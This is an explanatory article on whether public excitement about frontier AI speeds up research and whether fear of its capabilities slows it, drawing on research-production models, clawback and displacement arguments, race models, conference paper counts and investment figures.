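# Does excitement about leading AI systems speed up the field, and can fear of their capabilities slow it down?

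## How excitement and fear could change the pace of AI research

Since the 1950s, AI research has had bursts of rapid growth and "AI winters", periods of reduced funding and interest after AI failed to meet expectations. Public and professional enthusiasm has risen and fallen along with the amount of research, but it is unclear how much the enthusiasm caused those changes.

Excitement here means raised expectations of a technology among researchers, investors, officials or the public after a visible success. Fear means a belief that a capability is dangerous, or a moral dislike of it, that is strong enough to change what people fund, build or permit. The pace of AI is how fast the capabilities of the best systems improve. Counting papers and products is a poor way to measure this pace, because a field can publish twice as much without its best systems improving any faster.

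Excitement may speed up AI research and fear may slow it down, but each can also do the opposite. A celebrated result can slow progress by crowding researchers into one approach, and an alarming one can speed it up by convincing a government that it has to develop the technology before someone else does. Any speed-up may be temporary.

### Language models, compute and open weights

Most of the systems that now cause excitement or alarm are large language models. A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers called parameters or "weights". During training, a computer feeds the network text, compares the network's prediction of the next word with the actual next word, and adjusts the parameters to make the correct word slightly more probable. It does this billions of times. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) described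 GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on 8 million web pages. Nobody had trained it specifically to translate, summarise or answer questions, but it had begun to do all three, mostly not very well.

GPT-2 was a scaled-up version of an earlier model, with more than ten times the parameters and data, and its developers expected further gains from more data and more compute (the computing power used to train and run AI systems). Compute costs money, so investors' expectations can affect capabilities fairly directly, because a company that raises more can train a bigger model.

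Developers usually train a model further to make it useful in conversation. OpenAI (2022) made ChatGPT by having people write sample conversations and rank alternative answers, then adjusting the model towards the kind of answer people ranked highly.

A developer can keep a model's trained parameters, or weights, on its own servers and sell access, or it can release an open-weight model by publishing them for anyone to download. Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) presented a family of models for researchers who lacked large computing facilities. Two years later, the Chinese company DeepSeek (2025) published the weights of its R1 model under a licence that lets others build on it and sell the result. Open weights could help excitement speed up research, because they give many more people a model to work with. They could also limit how much fear slows it down, because no company or government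 can recall the weights once thousands of people have copied them.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. In late 2026 the group includes GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*) and Gemini 4 Argon, which Google opened to everyone in October (Kavukcuoglu, *Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026). It also includes a model that Anthropic sells under two names, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable is open to all users and has strong safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity, while organisations must apply for Mythos.

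| Date | Event | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | AlexNet | A neural network wins an image-recognition contest by a wide margin and starts the present era of "deep learning" |
| March 2016 | AlphaGo | A Google DeepMind program beats Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players |
| 14 February 2019 | GPT-2 | OpenAI announces a language model and withholds the full version for fear of misuse |
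| 30 November 2022 | ChatGPT | OpenAI opens a free chatbot to the public |
| 24 February 2023 | LLaMA | Meta releases language models of up to 65 billion parameters to researchers |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek publishes an open-weight model that it rates level with OpenAI's o1 |
| 7 April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic keeps a model from general release because of its skill at finding software flaws |
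| 9 June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic gives the public a model of the same class, with safeguards |
| 30 September 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | Google announces its new frontier model after months of delay |
| 9 November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic releases faster and cheaper successors |
| Late 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI releases its new frontier model |

### From a visible success to faster progress

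The case for excitement as an accelerator runs like this:

1. An AI system does something that people outside the laboratory can see and judge.
2. Researchers, investors and officials expect more of AI than they did before.
3. People move into the field, and companies and governments spend more on it.
4. The extra people and money become extra work: more experiments, larger training runs.
5. The best systems reach a given level of ability sooner than they otherwise would have.

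A technical advance can start the chain only if people notice it. OpenAI said at ChatGPT's launch that the underlying model came from a series that had finished training in early 2022, so much of the capability existed months before the public excitement. OpenAI's staff also underestimated how popular the chatbot would be. The programmer Simon Willison quotes an account of a staff betting pool on how many people would try ChatGPT in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, but more than a million people tried it within five days.

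New investment can also fail to produce more research. If trained researchers and suitable chips are scarce, it mostly raises salaries and chip prices for a year or two.

Extra work may not produce better systems, though, and this is the step most likely to fail. When many newcomers work on the same problems at once, some of their work duplicates what others are doing, which economists call "stepping on toes". The field can also lose part of an early speed-up later because it has already made the easy gains. Katja Grace raises a version of this possibility in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). If the money available for hardware grows by a certain amount each year whatever happens, pushing ahead now may simply mean going slower later, with powerful AI arriving at about the same date. *Below the Surface* (2026) describes funding, researchers and papers growing together across science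 while breakthroughs fail to keep up, which gives some reason to doubt that results grow as fast as effort.

### From a feared capability to slower progress

The corresponding case for fear as a brake has the same shape:

1. An AI system shows a capability that people consider dangerous or wrong, or people come to expect that it soon will.
2. Concern spreads among researchers, executives, officials or voters.
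3. Companies hold something back, or governments restrict it.
4. Less of the feared work gets done.
5. The best systems reach a given level of ability later than they otherwise would have.

The third step need not involve a law. Grace argues that if people came to condemn AI progress broadly, this would influence job choices and company policies as well as national legislation. Researchers might avoid a line of work because their colleagues would think badly of them, much as most people avoid wearing Victorian dress in the street without having agreed to. On this view, restraint can spread between countries without a treaty. It can also fail to reach the people whose choices matter most. Grace guesses, while admitting to having little evidence, that persuading about ten leaders of AI laboratories would produce a decent slowdown.

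The weakest link in this chain is between acting on fear and slowing the research. A company that withholds a model has already built it. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that it would not make Claude Mythos Preview generally available, and Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) dates the public release of a model of that class to 9 June, two months later. Public access was delayed, but development continued. Government action can have the same limit. Gangwar (2026) recalls in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* that US government directives pulled earlier Fable and Mythos models from use. By November, Anthropic was selling their successors.

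Delaying a release may still slow the field indirectly, because outsiders cannot build on the system until it is released and the company forgoes some revenue. In 2019, OpenAI made the stronger claim that the techniques behind GPT-2 were so basic to AI that nobody could control such research without slowing AI as a whole. It also conceded that other researchers had the skill to reproduce the model, and hoped only to limit how many would do so at first and to gain time for discussion.

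The same event can provoke both excitement that speeds up research and fear that slows it down. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, Jeremy Howard (2019) reported both amazement and concern, along with complaints from academic language researchers that OpenAI had withheld the model only to win media attention. OpenAI ended the section of its announcement on withholding the model by inviting people "excited about working on cutting-edge language models" to apply for jobs. If the pace of research does not change after such an event, excitement and fear may still have affected it, because their effects could have cancelled out.

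### Speed, direction and place

Grace uses "slowing down AI" to cover slower progress in general, a shift of effort from riskier work to other work, and a halt to some kinds of system until their developers can show that they are safe. Separating these three outcomes helps when measuring effects.

A change of speed means that the best AI systems improve faster or more slowly. A change of direction means that people work on different problems. A change of place means that the same work moves to another country, company or funder. When restraint causes the move, it is called displacement.

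The usual statistics don't separate changes in the total amount of research from its movement between fields or countries. The number of AI papers rises if science as a whole expands, but also if computer scientists leave other subjects for AI. Some have done so. Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) found in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* that more than half of the moves between subfields of computer science ended in AI. Counting work in a single country can make movement look like a loss. If a law stops a hundred projects and seventy of them restart abroad, the national figures show a loss of a hundred, while the world has lost thirty, plus the time the other seventy took to move.

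Changes in what researchers work on, and where, can later affect the pace of research. If researchers leave a dozen minor approaches for the one that currently works best, the best systems may improve quickly for some years and then stall for lack of alternatives. Projects that move to a country with fewer chips will probably advance more slowly.

### Fear of the technology and fear of a rival

Fear of a technology gives an organization reason to hold back, but the same organization often also fears that a rival will get it first, which gives it reason to hurry. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release, but also argued that the model's abilities were another reason why the United States and its allies must keep a "decisive lead" in AI. Khaleej Times' *Google announces Gemini 4 flagship AI model after months of delays* (2026) reported that Google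 gave Gemini 4 Argon to selected cybersecurity partners and joined a voluntary US process for government access before release. It also described the model as an attempt to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI.

Commercial rivalry alone can make AI companies hurry. Storyboard18's *OpenAI fast-tracks GPT-5.2 launch after internal 'code red'* reports that in December 2025 OpenAI sped up work on its GPT-5.2 model in response to Google's Gemini 3, and paused less central projects to free up staff. After the model was released, chief executive Sam Altman said that Gemini 3 had affected the company's figures less than feared.

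Grace uses a simple game to show how the two fears interact. Two players each decide whether to build a technology, at a cost of one unit. If only one of them builds, the builder takes ten units from the other. Without any danger in the technology itself, building always pays: a player gains 9 instead of 0 if the other holds back, and loses 1 instead of 10 if the other builds. Now let *p* be the chance that any building at all ends in a disaster that costs each player ten units. The expected payoffs to a player become:

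| | The other holds back | The other builds |
|---|---|---|
| Build | 9 − 20*p* | −1 − 10*p* |
| Hold back | 0 | −10 |

If *p* is below 45%, building is still the better choice whatever the other player does, and if *p* is above 90%, holding back is better. Grace picked the payoffs for illustration, so these percentages are not estimates for real AI. Between the two thresholds, each player does best by copying the other, so two players who are equally afraid of the technology may both stop or both race, depending on what each expects of the other. A survey showing that officials are worried about AI would therefore not reveal whether they will stop or race.

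### What would have happened anyway

Judging whether excitement sped up AI means comparing what happened with what would have happened without the exciting event. Nobody can observe that counterfactual, and it is unusually hard to reconstruct in AI because success, investment and progress have all risen together. CFG's *Beyond the AI Hype* describes technical breakthroughs that "spurred the rush of attention and investment". That is plausible, but it is also plausible that investment came first and paid for the compute behind the breakthroughs, or that cheaper chips encouraged both.

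Dates rule out some of these explanations. Excitement over ChatGPT cannot have produced a model that finished training months before ChatGPT launched. If a company needs a year to plan and train a system, a famous success six months before the system's release contributed little to it. Timing also makes the effect of fear hard to measure. Governments are most likely to impose limits when AI is advancing quickly, so a careless comparison of years with and without limits could make it look as if the limits sped up progress.

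A common way to deal with this is difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in a similar unaffected group. In an invented example, machine translation has a famous success and speech recognition has nothing comparable. Researchers in both fields track their progress in points per year on tests of similar difficulty.

| | Year before | Year after | Change |
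|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 10 | 18 | +8 |
| Speech recognition | 8 | 12 | +4 |

Speech recognition sped up by 4 points without any such success, perhaps because chips got cheaper for everybody. If translation would have sped up by the same 4 points anyway, the success accounts for only 4 of its 8 points, and looking at translation alone would overstate the effect.

This method works only if the two fields were on course for equal changes and the event does not affect the comparison field. Suppose some speech researchers left for translation, and that without their departure speech recognition would have reached 14, a rise of 6. Since the fields were on course for equal changes, translation would also have risen by 6 without the success. The success added 2 points to translation and took 2 from speech recognition, so the method reports an effect of 4 even though total progress has not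 changed. The apparent speedup comes entirely from researchers changing fields. Studies of restrictions have the same problem when work moves from the restricted country to the comparison country, because the same projects count once as a loss and again as a gain.

News of ChatGPT reached almost every AI laboratory and investor in the world, so there is no unaffected group to compare with the field as a whole. Researchers therefore study smaller units that an event affected unevenly, such as single discoveries, funding programmes or countries. This makes the cause easier to identify, but leaves room for dispute over whether findings about a funding programme also apply to frontier AI research.

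## What models say about speeding up or holding back a field

Economists often describe research with a production function, an equation that relates what goes into an activity to what comes out. The simplest version for research is:

*P* = *c* × *L*^λ

Here *P* is a year's progress, *L* is the number of researchers, and *c* stands for everything else, such as equipment. The power λ (lambda) is usually between 0 and 1, to allow for researchers duplicating each other's work. If λ were 1, twice as many researchers would make twice as much progress. If λ is 0.5, they make about 1.4 times as much, and doubling progress takes four times as many researchers. If λ is 0.75, twice as many researchers make about 1.7 times as much progress.

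Doubling the number of AI researchers would raise the overall pace by less than this, because the best systems also improve by using more compute. If more compute accounts for 60% of each year's improvement and better methods for 40%, extra researchers speed up only the 40%. The overall pace then rises by about 17% if λ is 0.5 and by about 27% if it is 0.75. Even these figures may be too high, because researchers need compute to test their ideas, and twice as many people sharing the same chips can't run twice as many large experiments.

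### Current estimates

Some recent work measures how much research has achieved but doesn't show what twice as many researchers would have achieved. Patel and Han (2026, *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*) trained small models on different combinations of the public methods and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the compute needed for a given test score by a factor of 12.0, and better model designs and training methods cut it by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains multiply, the 2025 combination needed about 1/44 as much compute as the 2019 one. The training runs were tiny by frontier standards, so the split may differ for frontier models.

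In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, volunteers try to train a small language model as quickly as possible on standard hardware. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive ...* reports that they have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two since May 2024. METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities and risks, interviewed two of the most active contributors and estimated that each 1% speed-up took roughly 16 hours of work, most of it spent on ideas that failed. At that rate the whole improvement took about 5,600 hours, or three years of one person's work. This is an average, and λ depends on how the hours needed for each speed-up change when more people join in at once.

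Anthropic's case comes closer to a test of λ, because AI may have quickly added a great deal of research labour there. METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data. It estimated that scores on a broad index of capabilities have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Its best guess is that about 80% of the current speed-up comes from using AI in the research, Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind that figure.

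If AI accounts for 80% of the rise from 1 to 1.9, it has multiplied the pace by about 1.7. The λ this implies depends on how much labour AI added. Staff who use the strongest internal model told METR that it makes them about 12 times as productive, which would put λ near 0.2, but people may well overestimate how much a tool helps them. METR's *Notes* summarise a more cautious calculation by Thomas Kwa, who argues that an eightfold rise in the code Anthropic's contributors merge each day implies that coding agents have more than doubled individual researchers' output. If labour had only doubled, λ would be nearly 0.8. These estimates are rough, and their range is too wide to choose between 0.5 and 0.75.

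Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, draws the narrower conclusion that progress at Anthropic rules out the strictest economic view, in which extra labour makes little difference unless compute growth also speeds up. Research labour there has grown faster and the pace of progress has roughly doubled, even though compute growth has not sped up. Davidson still thinks a shortage of compute could hold research back later.

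All of this assumes that AI caused the speed-up. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist doubts that in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a forum thread begun in 2024. OpenAI's models also started improving about twice as fast in 2024, when AI agents were too weak to be the cause. The likely cause was reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful attempts, which OpenAI used to produce "reasoning" models that work through a problem before answering. Anthropic may have had the same one-off gain a year later. If so, Anthropic's record provides little evidence about λ.

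### Why an early gain may shrink

An extra year's worth of research now may bring a later milestone forward by less than a year. Suppose that a future system takes a fixed amount of further work to build, and that a burst of excitement gets an extra year's work done at today's rate. If the field is working twice as fast by the time it nears that system, it could have done the same work then in six months. The system therefore arrives six months early, and the other six months are the clawback, the part of the early speed-up that the field later loses.

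Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of language models on human preferences, made an argument of this kind in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023). He mainly discussed agents, programs that use a language model to carry out a task in many steps. Companies were investing billions in larger language models. If they were investing only millions in agents, he argued, many easy improvements would remain, and later investors would find them quickly. He guessed that speeding up AI by one day through better agents would slow later progress by about half a day, and he was sympathetic to estimates from 0 to 0.9 days.

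In a separate online discussion, Christiano gave a similar figure for AI as a whole. He thought that making AI look a year more advanced now might plausibly bring later milestones forward by half a year. Excitement can speed up investment, product development and the training of new researchers, but each still takes time.

Christiano points out, for example, that if AI companies buy every available graphics processor today, they can train bigger models next year. To grow again, they must wait for the manufacturer TSMC to make more chips, and after that for somebody to build new factories. He also imagines that someone had trained GPT-4 in 2012 for $250 million, with a larger research community and many more of that era's slower computers. Further progress would then have been harder, because spending would already have been so high.

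Clawback must average zero across all parts of AI, because moving every part forward by a day would bring later milestones exactly one day sooner. Christiano thinks it is probably positive for software and for investment in machine learning, and well below zero for compute. A day gained in chip production would then bring later milestones forward by more than a day. If he is right, excitement has a more lasting effect when it leads people to fund chip factories than when it leads them to fund chatbot apps.

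Christiano also thinks that time close to the arrival of dangerous systems is more valuable than time now, perhaps twice as valuable, because safety researchers will have more realistic systems to study. Losing a day now and regaining half a day later would then roughly cancel out. Someone could reject this judgement about the value of delay while accepting his estimate of how much lost time is regained.

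### Whether early gains compound

Researchers at Conjecture, an AI safety company, objected to this reasoning. They argued that progress often looks exponential until a line of research runs out, so even a slight early speedup can have large consequences later.

Critics replied that an exponential curve has no memory. Suppose that capability, on some invented scale, doubles every year, and that a breakthrough doubles it once more at the start:

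| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the breakthrough | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
| With the breakthrough | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |

A one-off doubling brings every milestone forward by exactly one doubling time, however far away the milestone is. Here that is one year, so a system that scores 64 arrives in year 5 instead of year 6. The gap between the rows grows from 1 to 64, which seems to support Conjecture's worry, but the time gained stays at one year. One critic added that the "small" push in Conjecture's own graph equaled a third to a half of all the time left before dangerous AI.

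The early lead in the table neither grows nor shrinks. This rebuts the claim that growth by itself enlarges a lead, but it doesn't establish Christiano's clawback, in which the lead shrinks. He gets that result by assuming that some inputs, such as chip production and the training of scientists, proceed partly on a schedule that doesn't depend on what AI can do. The lead could also grow if a striking success attracted more money than the same level of ability would have attracted a year later. How investors react to a surprise therefore matters more to this dispute than the shape of the curve.

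Both sides cited the history of chain-of-thought prompting, in which a user gets a language model to write out its reasoning step by step. Conjecture's researchers said that the trick took a few years to spread beyond a small circle around a text game called AI Dungeon, and that this delay greatly slowed progress. Christiano answered that several people had found it independently within two months of GPT-3's release in 2020, and that it became popular when models were good enough to benefit from it. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) fits his account fairly well. It says that GPT-4 could already use chain-of-thought reasoning productively, which led the company to develop its later reasoning models. If this account is right, publicizing the trick earlier would not have sped up the field much.

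### Investment and policy

In his essay, Christiano defended publishing information about what AI systems can and cannot do. He accepted that this information could excite investors and so speed up the field, but he expected it to have a larger effect on the policies of governments and AI companies.

The people most eager to build powerful AI were already pushing hard and running short of compute, money and trained scientists, so a further rise in enthusiasm would add less than the one before. Policy makers had no such shortage, and Christiano thought their reactions depended heavily on whether people agreed about what AI could do. Outsiders also learn more from published tests than insiders do, because an engineer who works with a language model every day already has a good sense of its abilities, while an official may have almost none.

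He also doubted that any single source of excitement could matter very much, because so many things affect progress. He wrote that people warn about acceleration from so many products, ideas and bursts of media attention that these supposed causes together seem to explain "way more than 100%" of the variation in pace.

Christiano's "wild guess" was that the benefits of sharing information about capabilities were five to ten times the harm from acceleration. That ratio includes his views on how much understanding reduces risk, so it doesn't compare how much policy slows AI with how much investment speeds it up. He disclosed that he had helped start the testing project whose publications he was defending.

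### Pretraining loss in 2026

If clawback is large, heavy investment in AI after ChatGPT should have made later progress slower than it would otherwise have been. But by one important measure, the fastest improvement on record came in 2026.

That measure is pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, which shows how badly a model predicts the next piece of text after its initial training. Lower is better. OpenAI has published the loss of 13 of its models on a sample of its own code that it kept out of their training. The loss is about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to these figures for METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has fallen seven times as fast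 since February 2026, by about 0.156 a year.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic shows a slowdown once AI's own contribution to research is removed. That contribution could have hidden one, because Christiano's argument depends on a shortage of inputs such as skilled labour, and AI can now supply some of that labour. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and only a smaller part of it to automation. Even if AI was responsible for half of the increase, loss would still have fallen by about 0.089 a year without it, four times the old rate. The same calculation for Anthropic, using METR's 80%, leaves a pace about 1.2 times the old one.

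OpenAI's explanation suggests that clawback may only be delayed. If money spent in 2023 or 2024 takes years to produce a better model, the gains from that spending are still arriving, and the harder problems come afterwards.

The forum user gw (2026) reads the same figures differently in *gw's Shortform*. In gw's account, OpenAI failed for two years to scale up its pretraining, fixed the problem around March 2026, and then used two years of accumulated research and spare compute within a few months. That would be clawback in reverse, because slow progress left easy gains for later.

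Pretraining loss also misses a good deal of progress. Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that it does not depend on reinforcement learning. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. The blogger thezvi observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, while OpenAI's models improved a great deal through later stages of training. thezvi also reports, but doubts, the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the bend in the graph comes from how OpenAI took the measurements.

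Broader measures show an earlier acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds one around the arrival of reasoning models on three of the four measures it examined. It finds none on the fourth, a programming test that allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools.

The seven-fold figure exaggerates how suddenly OpenAI's models began to improve, but no measure here shows the field slowing down. This does not refute Christiano's claim, which compares the present with a world in which the early investment never happened. In that world, AI might have been worse in 2026 but improving even faster than it is now. His half-day figure is still a guess, and no visible slowdown has supported it in the three years since he made it.

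### How displacement shrinks a slowdown

The same equation can show what happens when fear leads one country to hold back. Suppose the country does 60% of the world's frontier AI research and cuts it by half. If none of the cut work moves abroad, world research falls by 30%. If 70% of the cut work moves abroad and continues just as well, world research falls by 9%.

Losing some researchers also removes some duplicated work ("stepping on toes"), which reduces the effect further. The figures in the table are for λ = 0.5 and a milestone that is five years away at the original pace. For simplicity, they assume that all progress comes from research.

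| What happens to the restrained work | World research | Pace | Delay to the milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of it moves | 70% | 84% | 12 months |
| 70% moves and is half as productive | 80.5% | 90% | 7 months |
| 70% moves and is equally productive | 91% | 95% | 3 months |
| All of it moves and is equally productive | 100% | 100% | None |
| All of it moves, and rivals add a fifth as much again | 106% | 103% | 2 months early |

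A law that halves research in the leading country might therefore delay AI by a year, three months or not at all. If compute supplied 60% of progress and the law didn't affect compute, the three-month delay would shrink to about one month. The shares in the table are invented, but economists have measured displacement in stem cell research, which gives some idea of realistic values.

A worldwide pause avoids displacement, but clawback could still occur. If every company stopped training larger models for a year while chip factories kept running, the companies could restart with more chips and move faster than before. If Christiano's figure of one-half applied here, a year's pause would delay later systems by six months. Christiano says he is ambivalent about many forms of pause for similar reasons.

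### The arms-race objection

In 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander raised a well-known objection to slowing AI down: if the more careful companies hold back, less careful ones, or China, may take the lead. This is partly a claim that displacement is high, which corresponds to the lower rows of the table. It is also about who leads, since Alexander would count losing the lead to them as a loss even if the pace stayed the same.

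One of two answers to this kind of objection in Grace's essay on slowing AI is that even a temporary delay can be worthwhile, because rivals need time to catch up and people can use that time. In the table, restraint has some effect in every row where rivals replace less than all of the lost work. For the objection to hold, nearly all of the work, not just some of it, would have to move to rivals, or the new leaders would have to be dangerous enough to outweigh the benefit of the delay.

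Grace also responds that coordination is often ordinary and doesn't require anything close to a world government. If professional disapproval of a project spreads to researchers in several countries, some will refuse to join it wherever it moves, so less work will be displaced.

Alexander's objection is strongest when a rival already has the staff and chips to continue and does not share the fear. Grace's reply is strongest when the work depends on scarce people or equipment that cannot easily move, or when the fear spreads to the rival. The rate of displacement is an assumption in the arithmetic, so the result cannot show which case describes AI.

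### Competing firms

A University of Chicago working paper models a race in which firms respond to their competitors. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed improves a firm's chance of being first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do. Spending on safety lowers the chance of a disaster but delays AGI.

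When more firms share the same total resources, they shift more of those resources from safety to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster once somebody builds it. Excitement could therefore speed up AI by attracting new companies, even if they only took staff and money from existing ones. The simple production function would show no change, because the number of researchers is the same.

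There is also a critical number of firms, below which building AGI has a positive expected payoff for them. Above it, they race even though the expected payoff is negative, so a firm could fully share the public's fear and still not slow down.

In this model, giving each firm more resources always brings the expected arrival of AGI forward, but the effect on the risk of disaster changes direction at the critical number of firms. Mergers, limits on resources and ways for firms to commit themselves to caution can improve matters in some circumstances. A cautious public project entering the race can also help, even though it adds a competitor.

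## Counts of papers, researchers and money after well-known AI successes

If excitement speeds up AI research, it should first change what researchers work on and how much investors spend. Both changed a great deal after ChatGPT was released, but the total number of papers at the main AI conferences was already growing about as fast before then.

### Papers at the main conferences

AI researchers publish much of their best-known work at annual conferences, where reviewers choose among the submissions. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, counted 80,814 papers that five leading conferences accepted between 2017 and 2025, and used software to pick out each paper's keywords. Papers with a language-model keyword stayed below 340 a year through 2022, then jumped:

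| Year | All papers | Language models | Diffusion models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 8,733 | under 340 (under 4%) | 128 (1.5%) |
| 2023 | 12,121 | 944 (8%) | 757 (6%) |
| 2025 | 19,800 | 3,720 (19%) | 2,101 (11%) |

The total grew by about 29% a year from 2017 to 2022 and by about 31% a year from 2022 to 2025. Khanbayov and Kurban describe an acceleration from 2022 onward. The number of papers added each year did increase, but the percentage growth rate barely did. On these figures, research after ChatGPT seems to have changed much more in direction than in amount. However, the conferences decide how many papers to accept, so research could have grown more than the number of accepted papers.

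The number of papers without a language-model keyword nearly doubled between 2022 and 2025, so language models did not simply push out other research. Some older topics did stall. At ACL, the main conference on language processing, the number of papers on neural machine translation peaked at 64 in 2019 and has been flat since 2022.

Papers on diffusion models, which generate images by starting from random noise and removing it step by step, increased about as abruptly as papers on language models. The number of reinforcement learning papers grew steadily, rising every year from 138 in 2017 to 1,202 in 2025. Because the conferences grew almost as fast, reinforcement learning's share of all papers rose only from 5.6% to 6.1%.

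That is a little surprising, because AlphaGo's very famous victory over Lee Sedol in March 2016 used reinforcement learning. The counts begin too late to show any rush of researchers in the months after the match, but the victory did not set off a lasting rise in the method's share. Growth picked up in 2024 and 2025, and Khanbayov and Kurban suggest that research on language models, which by then relied on reinforcement learning, created a second wave of interest.

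The counts don't show what caused the overall growth. Excitement over ChatGPT is an obvious possible cause of the surge in language-model papers, but authors submit conference papers months before they appear, so some of the 2023 papers probably came from work that was already under way when ChatGPT was released. Meta's release of LLaMA in February 2023 also gave many more researchers a model to study. Some of the change is in vocabulary. The number of ACL papers labelled "large language models" rose from 5 in 2022 to 447 in 2025, partly because authors began using that label for work they used to label "pre-trained language models". The broader count in the table is less affected by this change, since both labels contain the phrase "language model".

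Most topics that grow quickly at first do not go on to surge. Khanbayov and Kurban wrote a rule to predict surges, which picked topics that were new, fast-growing, present at three or more of the conferences, and still fairly small. They fixed the rule using data up to 2021 and applied it to 223 topics as of 2022. It picked out 71, of which only 19 at least tripled in the next three years. That 27% success rate is twice the 13.5% rate among all the topics, so early growth does predict later growth to some extent. Federated learning, which trains a model across many devices without pooling their data, was one of the topics that fell short, peaking at 2.5 times its 2022 level.

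### Newcomers, changes of topic and changes of venue

A conference can gain language-model papers because new people enter research, because existing researchers change topic, or because researchers already working on language models submit their papers there instead of to another conference. The last of these does not increase the total amount of research.

Jurgens (2026), in *The Future of NLP May Not Be at NLP Conferences*, tried to separate these using about 63,000 papers on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language. The papers appeared at 23 conferences and journals between 2010 and 2026. Jurgens followed 4,181 established researchers who had published at least three NLP papers between 2015 and 2020, had devoted at least half of their papers to NLP, and published on it again after 2020. From 2015–2020 to 2021–2026, the average share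 of their papers at general machine-learning conferences rose by 8.6 percentage points, while the share at specialist language conferences fell by about as much.

To see why, Jurgens divided the gain into a part due to topics and a part due to venues. For example, a group might publish 10% of its translation papers and 40% of its papers on training methods at general conferences. If the group writes less about translation and more about training methods, general conferences gain papers even though those percentages stay the same. If the group's topics stay the same but it starts sending 20% of its translation papers to general conferences, the gain is due entirely to venues.

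About 58% of the general conferences' gain came from papers on the same topics going to different venues. (This calculation weights every paper equally, while the 8.6-point figure weights every researcher equally, so the 58% can't be applied to the 8.6 points.) The share depends on how finely one divides the topics, and these labels were very broad. About 74% of the papers fell under "Artificial Intelligence", so a researcher who left translation to train large language models could count as having stayed on the same topic. When Jurgens sorted the papers into 50 finer groups, the researchers who had moved away from the language conferences had changed topic noticeably more than those who stayed.

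The shift from language conferences to general ones seems to have begun between 2020 and 2022, mostly before ChatGPT. Researchers may also have had a reason to move other than excitement about capabilities, because papers at general conferences collected 75% to 118% more citations than closely matched papers at language conferences. Jurgens does not claim that the venue itself caused the difference.

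New language researchers also shifted toward general conferences. Jurgens looked at 3,568 people who had recently begun publishing on language and had written at least three papers as first author. Of those who started in 2019, 84% published most of their first three papers at language conferences and 5% at general ones. For those who started in 2024, the figures were 74% and 21%. These percentages don't show how many new researchers would have chosen another subject if ChatGPT had never appeared.

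Jurgens' selection of established researchers also gives some indication of departures. Of 5,403 who otherwise qualified, 1,222 dropped out of the sample because they published nothing on language processing after 2020 at any of the venues in the study. Some will have retired or changed subject. Others may have joined frontier laboratories that publish little, in which case they would disappear from the conference record while still working in AI.

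Interest also spread well beyond computer science. *Academic collaboration on large language model studies increases overall* (Li, Dinh and colleagues, 2024) compared 59,293 papers on language models from 27 fields, published up to September 2024, with samples of other machine-learning papers and of papers from the rest of science. After ChatGPT's release, language-model papers in computer science and social science had authors from a more varied mix of institutions and departments, and this variety grew more than in the comparison groups. Much of this work, such as doctors testing a chatbot on patient records, adds to the count of language-model papers without making frontier models better.

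### Investment

Money is a more direct input to frontier AI than conference papers because it buys compute. Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026), an annual collection of statistics on AI, reports that private investment in the field grew 127.5% in 2025. Investment in generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content, more than tripled. AI to ROI's *The 2026 Stanford HAI 2026 AI Index Report* lists $581.7 billion of total corporate investment, of which $344.7 billion was private investment, including $170.9 billion for generative AI companies.

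These figures imply that private investment was about $152 billion in 2024 and rose by about $193 billion the next year. Generative AI accounted for at least 59% of the increase. The number of newly funded AI companies rose by 71%, much less than investment did, while the number of deals of a billion dollars or more nearly doubled. Much of the new money therefore went into larger deals.

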